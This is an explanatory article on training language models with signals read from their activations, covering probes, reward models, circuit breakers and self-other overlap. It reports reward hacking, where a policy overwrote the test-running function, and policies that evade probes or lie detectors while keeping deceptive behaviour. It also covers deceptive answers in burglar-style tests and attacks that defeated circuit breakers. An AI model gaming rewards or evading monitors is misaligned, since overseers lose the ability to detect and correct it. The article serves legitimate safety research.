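# Training language models on signals read from their internal activations

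## Activations, probes and how language models are trained

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it by running it on examples, scoring the results, and adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) so that later results score better. Most of these scores depend only on the text the model produces. For example, a person may compare two answers, or a program may check whether code runs. This is called output-based feedback.

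A model computes many intermediate values, called activations, as it turns input into output. Researchers can read some properties of a text from these values, such as whether a request concerns a cyberattack. A representation-based training signal is a reward, loss, label or intervention that developers compute from a model's activations and use in training. Such signals are attractive because activations may hold information that the text lacks. However, training also changes the activations, so a measurement that worked before training may not work afterward.

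### From a sentence to a probability

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is" has five. A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers (several thousand in a large model). The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers.

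Every layer performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The vector at "is" receives a weighted sum of information from the tokens up to that point, and in this sentence a useful weighting would favour "capital" and "Australia". The second is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Both operations add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, which helps explain why a single middle layer can be so informative.

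After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "is" with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Canberra" might receive 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.06. A sampling program picks one token and adds it to the sentence, and the process repeats.

An 80-layer model given a five-token prompt computes 400 residual stream vectors before it produces its first new word. Someone who reads the output sees only the chosen tokens. The term "activations" also covers other intermediate values, but most work on probes uses the residual stream at one layer.

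### What a probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as falsehood, from activations. The simplest kind is linear. It takes one activation vector h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector of learned weights with the same length as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and b is a learned number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total z = w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimate of the probability that the property is present.

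For example, if h has two entries, with h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.5, so p = sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82. If h were (0, −1), the total would be −1.5 and p would be about 0.18. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

The standard recipe, described in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), is to collect labelled texts, run them through the language model, store the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression, which is the formula above. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a text that has the property and −log(1 − p) for a text that does not. A score of 0.82 thus gives a loss of 0.20 if the label is "yes" and 1.70 if it is "no".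 Fitting changes only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. Since the model computes its activations anyway, running the finished probe adds very little computation.

Probing is a simple method, but the choice of training texts matters. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o write the examples, but its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words to mark the stakes as high or low, so a probe trained on them might have learned little beyond those words. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write queries for each. They also discarded samples that a simple word-counting classifier labelled mainly on the basis of telltale words such as "trivial".

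### Long texts and attention probes

A conversation has many tokens and so many activation vectors, which a probe must combine into one score. Averaging the token scores is the obvious method, but it can miss a single incriminating token. If 99 tokens score −1 each and the incriminating one scores 5, the average is −0.94, and the probe does not flag the conversation.

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve weight. Besides a vector v that scores each token it has a second vector q that determines the weights:

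score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

If q·h is 5 at the incriminating token and 0 at every other token, the incriminating token receives about 60% of the total weight and the combined score rises to about 2.6. That share shrinks as the text gets longer. Among a million other tokens, it would be roughly 0.015%.

A probe can be good on one kind of text and nearly useless on another, even when the underlying model has not changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on very long ones. The averaging linear probe missed 14% of the short attacks but 99% of the long ones, and an attention probe missed 10% and 88%. Training the attention probe on long prompts as well cut its misses on long attacks to about 1%, but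 took 22 times as much compute. Computing the attention-weighted average inside a sliding window of ten tokens and taking the highest window required less compute and missed 3%.

### How researchers judge a probe

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

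A probe flags a text when the text's score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of relevant texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the choice of threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed detection. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

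A probe with a high AUC can still miss many positive cases when its false-positive rate is kept low. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUC above 0.95 on their development data, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model they used as a classifier. Half the cases in their test sets were high-stakes. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, a probe with the same detection and false-positive rates would produce about 23 false alarms for every correct one.

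A probe is well calibrated if, among the texts to which it gives 0.8, for example, about 80% have the property. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged. Poor calibration may be harmless when the probe is used only to rank suspicious conversations. It matters much more when the score is used as a reward, because the size of the score then determines how strongly the model changes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the calibration of their probes before training a model on the scores.

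None of these numbers shows what the probe has learned. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites work in which an AUC of 0.998 did not mean that a monitor identified malicious content. A shortcut in the data, such as topic or style, may separate the two classes just as well.

Developers nonetheless deploy probes, usually as a cheap first filter. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini. They also found that a probe that passed only its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced in February 2026 that Anthropic had introduced probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's monitoring system also begins with a layer of probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

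### Reading a property that the model does not use

Suppose that the first entry of h records whether a text is true, but no later layer uses this entry. A probe could then read truth from h with perfect accuracy, even though changing the entry would not affect the model's output. This can happen because a transformer's activations contain a lot of information about its input, and any given answer depends on only part of it.

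According to Prasad and colleagues, accurate predictions across many contexts show that the activations contain information about a concept, but showing that the model uses that information requires an intervention. Researchers alter the activations along the relevant direction, which is called steering, and observe whether the behaviour changes in the expected way.

A probe can detect errors that steering does not correct. *Detection Without Correction*, a 2026 study of hallucination (confident statements of falsehoods), tested probes on seven language models and reports that steering the activations failed to correct the errors in any of them. This does not prove that the model does not use the property, since the direction or strength of the steering may have been wrong, but it does mean that detection accuracy alone is not evidence of control. In the same experiments, the model's confidence,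 measured by its output probabilities, detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes in every model above 410 million parameters. The probes' one clear advantage was that they could be used to flag hallucinations before the model had written anything.

### Sparse autoencoder features

With a probe, researchers decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, under the constraint that only a few directions may be active at once:

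h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero

Here c is a constant vector. Each direction d is a feature, and its coefficient f measures how active the feature is on a given token. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a name, such as "legal language" or "flattery". These names are interpretations and can be wrong. Prasad and colleagues, among others, use "feature" more broadly for any concept that a model represents internally, regardless of the tool used to detect it.

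### Three ways to train a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later training methods adapt it to particular tasks and standards of behavior.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. The loss is again −log p, where p is now the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

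In preference training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers commonly use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually itself a language model, which assigns each answer a number r such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). They then use r as the reward in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization instead trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Prasad and colleagues point out that many different learned reward models fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, and some of them score new answers very inaccurately.

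In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it generates itself. The model being trained is called the policy, and each response is called a rollout. A reward function scores each rollout, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. Most methods base the size of the update on the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. They don't use the raw reward because, on an easy prompt where every rollout scores 1, that score doesn't show that one rollout is better than another.

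*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), for example, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which estimates the expected reward from a group of rollouts. The policy, the small open model Qwen3-4B, writes 16 answers to each of 16 prompts at every step. If 4 of the 16 answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so the successful answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. GRPO then divides both advantages by the spread of the group's rewards.

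The policy-gradient update changes the weights so as to raise the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and to lower that of rollouts with a negative one, each in proportion to its size:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the expected reward, x is a prompt, y is a rollout and A is the rollout's advantage. The policy gives y the probability π(y | x), E is the average over prompts and rollouts, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The formula assumes that the reward for a finished rollout is a fixed number, which is false if the reward depends on the policy's own activations.

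Left alone, this procedure can carry a policy a long way from the fluent, broadly sensible model at the start. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference is typically a frozen copy, whose weights stay fixed while the policy changes. The training objective becomes

J − β · E[ log π(y | x) − log πref(y | x) ]

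where β sets the strength of the penalty. A rollout that the policy makes twice as probable as the frozen copy does contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. The comparison covers output probabilities only. Two models can agree closely on these while their activations differ, so the KL penalty restrains activations indirectly at best.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, short calls at a call centre may well be a sign of competent staff, and a manager could reasonably use call length to compare teams. But if the manager starts paying bonuses for short calls, some staff will hang up on customers with difficult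 problems, which shortens the average call but makes the service worse.

Reward hacking is the counterpart in machine learning, where a policy earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, the policy must solve programming problems, and its reward depends mainly on whether its program passes a set of tests. The flaw is that the program can overwrite the function that runs the tests, which earns the reward without solving the problem. Qwen3-4B learned to do this even though the researchers neither prompted it to cheat nor fine-tuned it on examples of cheating, and applied a KL penalty throughout.

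This is unsurprising given the policy-gradient formula. On a problem that is too hard for the policy, fifteen rollouts may fail without tampering with the tests while one overwrites them, perhaps by accident. That rollout has by far the largest advantage in its group, so the update makes similar rollouts more likely, even if there was no intention to deceive.

A probe's score is also a proxy, so the same pressure applies if developers put it into the reward. Even if the probe rarely errs on the texts its developers used to check it, the update favours whichever rollouts it scores too highly. As the policy's weights change, the same text can also produce different activations and hence a different score, which does not happen when the reward is computed from text alone. Wong and colleagues measure this effect as representation drift.

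## What makes a training signal representation-based

Representation drift can distort a training signal only if the signal depends on the activations of the model being trained (the learner). Many signals computed from activations do not depend on the learner's, because developers use a different model's activations. People use phrases such as "training on internals" for both cases, so they can easily misunderstand each other.

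Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, uses "interpretability-in-the-loop training" for any setup in which a system converts activations into numbers that feed into the loss or reward. The system could be a linear probe or, in principle, a team of researchers who study one set of activations for a week and then score it from 0 to 10. Representation-based signals are a wider category because they also include labels and interventions. For example, a probe that only selects training examples affects what the model learns, even though its output never appears in the loss.

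### Whose activations, and how they enter training

Suppose a probe detects false statements from the activations h at one layer. If developers attach it to the model being trained, a text's score is w·h_θ(text) + b, where θ is the model's current weights and w and b are the probe's fixed parameters. If they attach it to a frozen copy of the model, the score is w·h₀(text) + b, which stays the same for a given text throughout training.

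The score can then enter training in several ways. The most direct is to put it into the loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds weighted interpretability terms to the usual one:

loss = task loss + λ₁ · (interpretability loss 1) + λ₂ · (interpretability loss 2) + …

The training algorithm differentiates every term of the loss with respect to the weights, so it acts on the activations themselves. A loss that penalises a probe's score pushes the activation vector in the direction opposite to w. In the earlier two-entry example, moving the vector from (2, −1) to (0, −1) lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.18, possibly without changing the text. If the probe reads a frozen copy instead, the score of a given text is constant, so its derivative with respect to the learner's weights is zero. A frozen copy can therefore contribute to a loss only indirectly, for instance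 by supplying activations for the learner to match.

A reward works differently, even when the probe reads the learner. If the reward R depends on the weights as well as on the rollout y, the exact gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇R ]

Following the first term makes high-scoring rollouts more likely, while following the second would change the activations on the same rollout to raise its score. Standard policy-gradient methods compute only the first. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review posted on LessWrong in July 2026, credits this observation to Taufeeque and colleagues and concludes that a probe in the reward puts no direct pressure on the activations. The probe still puts pressure on the choice of text, and the activations can shift as a side effect.

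Developers can also use a detector to select or label data and then train on that data with an ordinary algorithm. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used an activation-based lie detector only to help label pairs of answers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a method that filters a model's own answers, keeping those that agree with its internal signals of truthfulness. The method reduced hallucinations. If developers select the data only once, before training, they can read activations from either the model being trained or a frozen copy, because the two are still identical.

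Finally, developers can change the activations or gradients while the model learns. They might add a direction associated with flattery to the activations during training and stop adding it afterwards. This doesn't require a score, but someone must first find the direction.

| How the reading enters training | Learner's own activations | Frozen copy's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A penalty on a probe's score changes the activations directly | The frozen copy supplies target activations for the learner to match |
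| Reward | A probe scores each rollout from the policy's activations | The frozen copy processes each rollout and a probe scores it |
| Data selection | A detector picks examples repeatedly, using the current weights | A detector labels or filters examples, using the original weights |
| Change to activations or gradients | Developers find a direction in the current model and add or remove it | Developers find a direction in the original model and apply it to the learner |

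The routes have more in common than the table suggests. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, which is that the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. Suppose that π₀ is equally likely to give a flattering and a plain answer, that their rewards are 1 and 0.5 because raters have a weakness for flattery, and that β is 0.5. The best policy then prefers the flattering answer by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. If a probe gives the two answers flattery scores of 1 and 0, subtracting half the score from the reward makes the odds even.

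Developers could pursue the same goal by steering the model towards flattery during training, so that it can fit the raters' choices without learning to flatter. They could also filter out the examples in which flattery explains the preference, or use inoculation prompting, in which they add a prompt requesting flattery during training and remove it afterwards. Inoculation prompting serves the same purpose but is not representation-based, because it doesn't use activations.

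Bhalla and colleagues tested the four methods on Llama-3.1-8B after planting traits such as overconfidence in the training data for 5% of prompts. The methods generally reduced the traits substantially, but filtering individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training does not reach, so two methods that agree in theory may still produce different models. Breaking the reward down by concept also assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent.

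### The fixed-text test

A developer can test whether a signal depends directly on the learner's activations or only on the text by holding the text fixed, varying the activations, and checking whether the signal changes. One way to do this is to give the same transcript to two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from one training run and compute the signal for each.

A probe that reads a frozen copy of the model always gives the same text the same score. The signal is representation-based because developers compute it from activations, but for the policy it works like output-based feedback, since the policy can raise its score only by writing something else. Prasad and colleagues chose this design for RLFR, their method of using probe scores as rewards. It protects the reward from drift in the policy's activations, but not from errors the probe made on some texts from the start.

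The usual reward model in preference training is surprisingly similar. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it as a linear head, meaning a vector u that turns the hidden representation of a prompt and response into a number:

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y)

Apart from the constant b and the sigmoid, this is the formula for a linear probe. The representation belongs to the reward model, so the reward for a fixed text stays the same when the policy changes. Reward models and probes differ in how developers train them. Fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged, whereas training a reward model usually adjusts the whole network until its last layer predicts the ratings. If developers froze the network and trained only u, the result would be a probe on a frozen copy. Byrnes likewise grants that there is no sharp line between a probe and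 an extra output head. Ordinary reward models can reasonably be classed as output-based feedback, but the boundary is a convention. An objection to every reward computed from any network's activations would also apply to most preference training.

Feedback from a chain-of-thought monitor is output-based, although people often describe such monitoring as looking inside the model. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and a monitor, usually another language model, reads that text for signs of misconduct. If the monitor's weights are fixed, its score for a given transcript does not depend on the activations of the model that wrote it. The feedback covers more of the output than feedback on the answer alone.

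Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", can fall on either side. Training the student on the teacher's answers involves no activations. Some versions also match hidden layers by adding a loss such as

‖W·h_student − h_teacher‖²

where W is a matrix that reconciles the different vector lengths. Changing the student's activations changes this loss even when the text is the same, so the signal is representation-based. Activation consistency training, which makes a model's activations similar on two versions of a prompt, passes the test for the same reason. Neither method requires anyone to know what the vectors mean. The worry that a probe's score may come apart from the property it stands for therefore has no direct application here, since there is no probe.

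The test gives an awkward answer for rewards based on a model's own confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward "self-certainty", which measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary V, its value at one position is

−(1/|V|) · Σⱼ log( |V| · pⱼ )

and the reward is the average over the response. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51. Two checkpoints will usually assign different probabilities to the same text, so the reward changes. However, the same is true of −log p, the ordinary loss in supervised fine-tuning, and of the KL penalty, and it would be odd to call those representation-based.

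A stricter version of the test holds both the text and the output probabilities fixed. The output of a probe on a middle layer can still change, because different activations can lead to the same probabilities, but self-certainty cannot, because it is calculated from those probabilities. Confidence rewards therefore use information beyond the text, but they reflect the activations only through the output probabilities, so they are best treated as a related but separate class.

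A model's self-assessed rewards can stop tracking its accuracy during training. Zhao and colleagues used one such reward to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without answers. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when it was trained with the correct answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared a range of these rewards and found that performance consistently rose and then fell. They attribute this to the rewards amplifying the model's existing preferences, which helps only when confidence and correctness agree at the outset. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the self-assessed reward keeps climbing while accuracy drops, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem.

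### What internal signals add to output-based feedback

Suppose a user asks two models, A and B, "Did you test this program before you sent it?", and both truthfully answer "No". Model A would have said so in any circumstances, but Model B would have lied if it hadn't believed that someone was watching.

A human rater who sees only these answers must give both models the same reward. A chain-of-thought monitor must do the same if neither model has written anything about being watched. A probe on a frozen copy must too, because the copy receives identical texts. A probe on each model's own activations might tell the models apart, provided they represent the belief in a form the probe can detect.

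Only a signal that depends on the learner's activations can contain information that is missing from the text. A signal from a frozen copy can only make information already in the text easier to extract, though that may be very useful.

Output-based feedback can also work here. Developers could ask model B the same question in a situation where it seems that nobody is watching, and the lie would then appear in the output. But they need a convincing situation for every property they care about, and a capable model may detect that the situation is artificial.

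The clearest practical advantage of representation-based signals is that they take less compute than text-based reward models. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear reward model that reads the hidden states of the model solving a problem. It has between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters, compared with 6.7 to 13 billion for the text-based reward models in the same tests. When it picked the best of several solutions on the MATH dataset, average accuracy was 57.5%, while the best text-based model reached 52.9%. Guo and colleagues used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, so the result doesn't show whether the scores would stay reliable as a training target.

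Prasad and colleagues estimated that computing rewards with probes cost roughly $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, while grading the same rollouts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,064. However, the probes were trained on labels from Gemini, so the saving comes from reusing its judgements cheaply, and a new property would require new labels. A frozen copy of the model also has to process every rollout again, which is unnecessary when the probe reads the policy's own activations.

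Internal signals can also be denser, providing more numbers per rollout. A program that passes or fails its tests yields one result for perhaps a thousand tokens, whereas the reward model of Guo and colleagues gives each token its own reward and then takes a weighted average, much as an attention probe does. In principle, the token rewards could help training single out the step where a solution went wrong. But the researchers fitted the model only to labels for whole solutions, so a low token reward does not necessarily mark an error. Ordinary reward models can also provide dense signals, since they can score the intermediate steps of a response, as Razin and colleagues point out.

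Text is much more legible than activations. A person who disagrees with a rating can read the answer and say why, but a probe's score of 0.82 comes with no reasons, and the thousands of numbers behind it mean nothing to a reader. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* uses this difference to argue for putting probes in the training signal instead of chain-of-thought monitors. People rely on reading chains of thought, so training against a monitor may make them less useful, whereas nobody was reading the raw activations. This is a fair point about what training might damage, but it doesn't make a probe's mistakes any easier to notice.

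The same post argues that probes are easier to check after training, because developers can hold out probes fitted on different data or at different layers, and can also fit new ones to the trained model. By contrast, if training against a chain-of-thought monitor moves some computation out of the text, no other monitor of that text will find it. The protection a held-out probe gives depends on how similar its errors are to those of the probe used in training, which the post acknowledges needs more study. For many tasks, output-based feedback is simpler to check, since a developer can run the program or look up the fact.

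### The four premises

The case for training on internal signals depends on four premises. The model must represent the property in question, and a probe must be able to read it on new data. The property must be harder to detect from the outputs than with the probe. Finally, the probe's score must keep tracking the property throughout training.

There is good evidence that models represent some useful properties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists probe studies of properties ranging from parts of speech to latent behaviours, and *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that hidden states were highly predictive of whether long answers were factual. Guo and colleagues averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B over each of its solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems and used a linear classifier to predict which solutions were correct, with about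 80% accuracy at every layer. The model solved 47% of the MATH problems on its first attempt in their main test, so always guessing "wrong" would be right only a little more than half the time.

The main objection is that the classifier sees activations from an entire solution, so it may partly be detecting hard problems, which produce more wrong answers, rather than errors in the reasoning. The evidence also comes mostly from properties that researchers can check against known answers, which they cannot do for whether a model believes it is being watched. They could train a probe on prompts that do and do not mention an observer, but it might learn only to recognise talk of observers. So this premise is well supported for correctness and factuality, but much less so for the beliefs and motives in the example of models A and B.

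Cundy and Gleave fitted their lie detector, a logistic regression on the middle layer, to 5% of a dataset of about 65,000 examples. On the same kind of data, it detected about 35% of deceptive answers with almost no false positives, and 99.8% with a false-positive rate of 25%. Their qualitative checks suggest it also worked well on other kinds of text.

Razin and colleagues provide indirect support from reward models. They compared models that apply a linear head to hidden representations with models that derive the reward from the probabilities of the response's tokens, using the same six language models and training data for both. The linear-head models performed better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, which suggests that hidden representations capture something more stable than the wording.

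However, that advantage disappeared when Razin and colleagues moved from general conversation to mathematics and code, where the token-based models did as well or better. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector relied partly on the syntax of an answer. More seriously, some of the cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues tested missed nearly every attack in very long prompts. A developer can reasonably expect a probe to work on new examples of a familiar kind of text, but has to test it separately on every other kind. This seriously limits a probe's use as a reward, because reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes and so keeps producing new kinds of text.

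The best evidence that outputs are a poorer source than activations comes from a comparison within one model. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B write 256 attempts to repair each of its hallucinations, then picked an attempt either by the scores of probes that read its activations or by the grades Gemma gave when asked. The success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes, so Gemma's activations evidently contained a better ranking of the attempts than its grades did.

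But a model's own verdict is only one way to use its output. A stronger text-based grader supplied the labels for those probes, so a sufficiently capable reader could detect the property from the outputs, and the probes' advantage over that grader was that they cost less. Output probabilities also did at least as well as probes in most of the models in *Detection Without Correction*, as did the best language-model classifier in the tests by McKenzie and colleagues. The premise is therefore strongest where the alternative is an expensive grader and the developer can afford to label data once. It could matter even more for properties like model B's belief, which no reader could detect from a single answer, but good labels are hardest to obtain for those properties.

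The fourth premise is the disputed one. Researchers can establish the first three on a fixed model, but training then changes that model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), probes remained usable after training on preferences, while supervised fine-tuning led to partial evasion. Cundy and Gleave obtained either honest policies or deceptive ones that escaped the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy, the strength of the KL penalty and the amount of exploration during training. The link can also weaken without pressure on the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that deception probes became much less accurate during ordinary reinforcement learning in which no probe contributed to the reward. Some researchers consider the risk serious enough to reserve internal signals for auditing, while others want to find out under which conditions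 the link holds.

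## Losses computed directly on activations

A probe's score comes under the most direct pressure when developers put it into the loss, because training then adjusts the activations themselves. The general form is

loss(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ · R(h_θ(x))

Here h_θ(x) is the activation for an input x, and R is a representation loss, such as a probe's score or the distance between h and a target vector. The task loss measures how well the model does its ordinary work, such as predicting good answers, and including it helps preserve the model's abilities. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reducing R and maintaining task performance.

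The gradient of R has two factors:

∇R = (∂R/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

∂R/∂h is how much R changes with each number in the activation, and ∂h/∂θ is how much those numbers change with each weight. If R is computed from the activations at layer 20, only the weights up to layer 20 receive a gradient from it. The later layers learn from the task loss alone, so they can adapt to whatever the earlier layers now produce.

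### A two-number example

Suppose the activation is (2, 1). A probe reads the first number as a measure of some unwanted property, and the model's output is the sum of the two numbers. The probe's reading is 2 and the output is 3. If training moves the activation to (0, 3), the reading falls to 0 but the output is still 3. The model behaves as before but now evades the probe, which requires no intention to deceive.

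To see why training might make this move, call the two numbers a and b, and let the task loss be (a + b − 3)², which is lowest when the output stays at 3. With a penalty on the probe's reading, the total is

(a + b − 3)² + λa²

This is zero at (0, 3) for every positive λ, so a gentler penalty slows the move without preventing it.

With the penalty alone, gradient descent on λa² would lower a and leave b at 1, so the output would fall from 3 to 1. Only the task loss raises b, because it penalises any output other than 3. Evasion is therefore most likely when the training data favour the behaviour that developers want to remove. If the data are neutral about that behaviour, the penalty has a better chance of changing it, although in a real network a and b depend on shared weights and may not move so independently. The task loss can stop the penalty from ruining useful outputs, but it can't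 distinguish a model that has lost the property from one that represents it in another direction, because their outputs are the same.

Probes at several layers help if the model would otherwise compute the property after the layer being read. But each linear probe reads only one direction among thousands. In the example, adding a second probe that reads b changes the total loss to (a + b − 3)² + λ(a² + b²). With λ = 1, the minimum is at (1, 1), where the output is 2. Training can no longer bring the penalty to zero without changing the output, but this requires a probe for every direction that affects the output.

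A richer target has the same effect because it specifies the whole vector. If the target is (0, 1), the squared distance from (0, 3) is 4, the same as from the starting point (2, 1), so the swap does not reduce the loss. The right vector is hard to know, so researchers have mostly used targets that the model computes itself, either before training or on a related prompt. Such a loss needs no probe, but it constrains only the inputs, token positions and layers it covers, and it can copy any bad behaviour in the target.

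### Circuit breakers

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a disguised request, known as a jailbreak, can still get an answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aimed to disrupt the model's processing whenever it begins to write something harmful, however the user phrased the request. They used one dataset of harmful text and another of ordinary conversations and refusals. On harmful text, the loss is

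ReLU( cos(h₀, h_θ) )

where h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the model and h_θ is the learner's activation on the same text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so there is no pressure to go beyond a right angle. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance ‖h_θ − h₀‖, which keeps the activations close to where they were.

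This loss is stricter than a penalty on one probe. Moving from (2, 1) to (0, 3) reduces the probe's reading to zero, but the cosine between the two vectors is still about 0.45. The loss does not constrain the activation's length, and Zou and colleagues noticed that lengths often increased dramatically on harmful text.

Across ten test conditions, circuit breakers reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B, with almost no change in general ability. The researchers also trained probes on the same data and stopped the model whenever a probe flagged a token. On the five conditions they compared, compliance in Mistral was 19.0% with a linear probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers, at similar rates of refusing harmless requests. With a small neural network as the probe, compliance was 14.3%.

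A month after Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as robust to unfamiliar attacks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for a class of attack that had succeeded 16% and 10% of the time in their tests. The result shows that a low loss on the training texts, even with good results on a range of tests, is weak evidence that a method will withstand inputs chosen to defeat it. It doesn't show how circuit breakers would perform against ordinary users, because this class of attack requires access to the model's internals, and Zou and colleagues had themselves described it as unrealistically strong. They had also found in their own experiments that protection against a category of harm depended largely on how close that category was to the training data.

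### Self-other overlap

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to reduce deception without labelling any text as deceptive. They took the idea from neuroscience, where some research links empathy to similar brain activity when people think about themselves and about others. Their training prompts come in pairs. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two activations at one layer:

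(1/d) · ‖h_θ(self prompt) − h_θ(other prompt)‖²

where d is the number of entries in the vector. The researchers included no task loss for the language models, although they did include a comparable term when they trained small game-playing agents.

The main test gives the model the goal of having an expensive object, and a burglar, Bob, asks which of two rooms contains it. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The table shows how often each model gave a deceptive answer before and after training, averaged over five training runs.

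| Model | Burglar test | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |

Telling the models to be honest had almost no effect. General ability was unchanged in Mistral and fell slightly in the two larger models. All three models were still at least 95% accurate at identifying where Bob believed an object was, so training had not erased the distinction between self and other.

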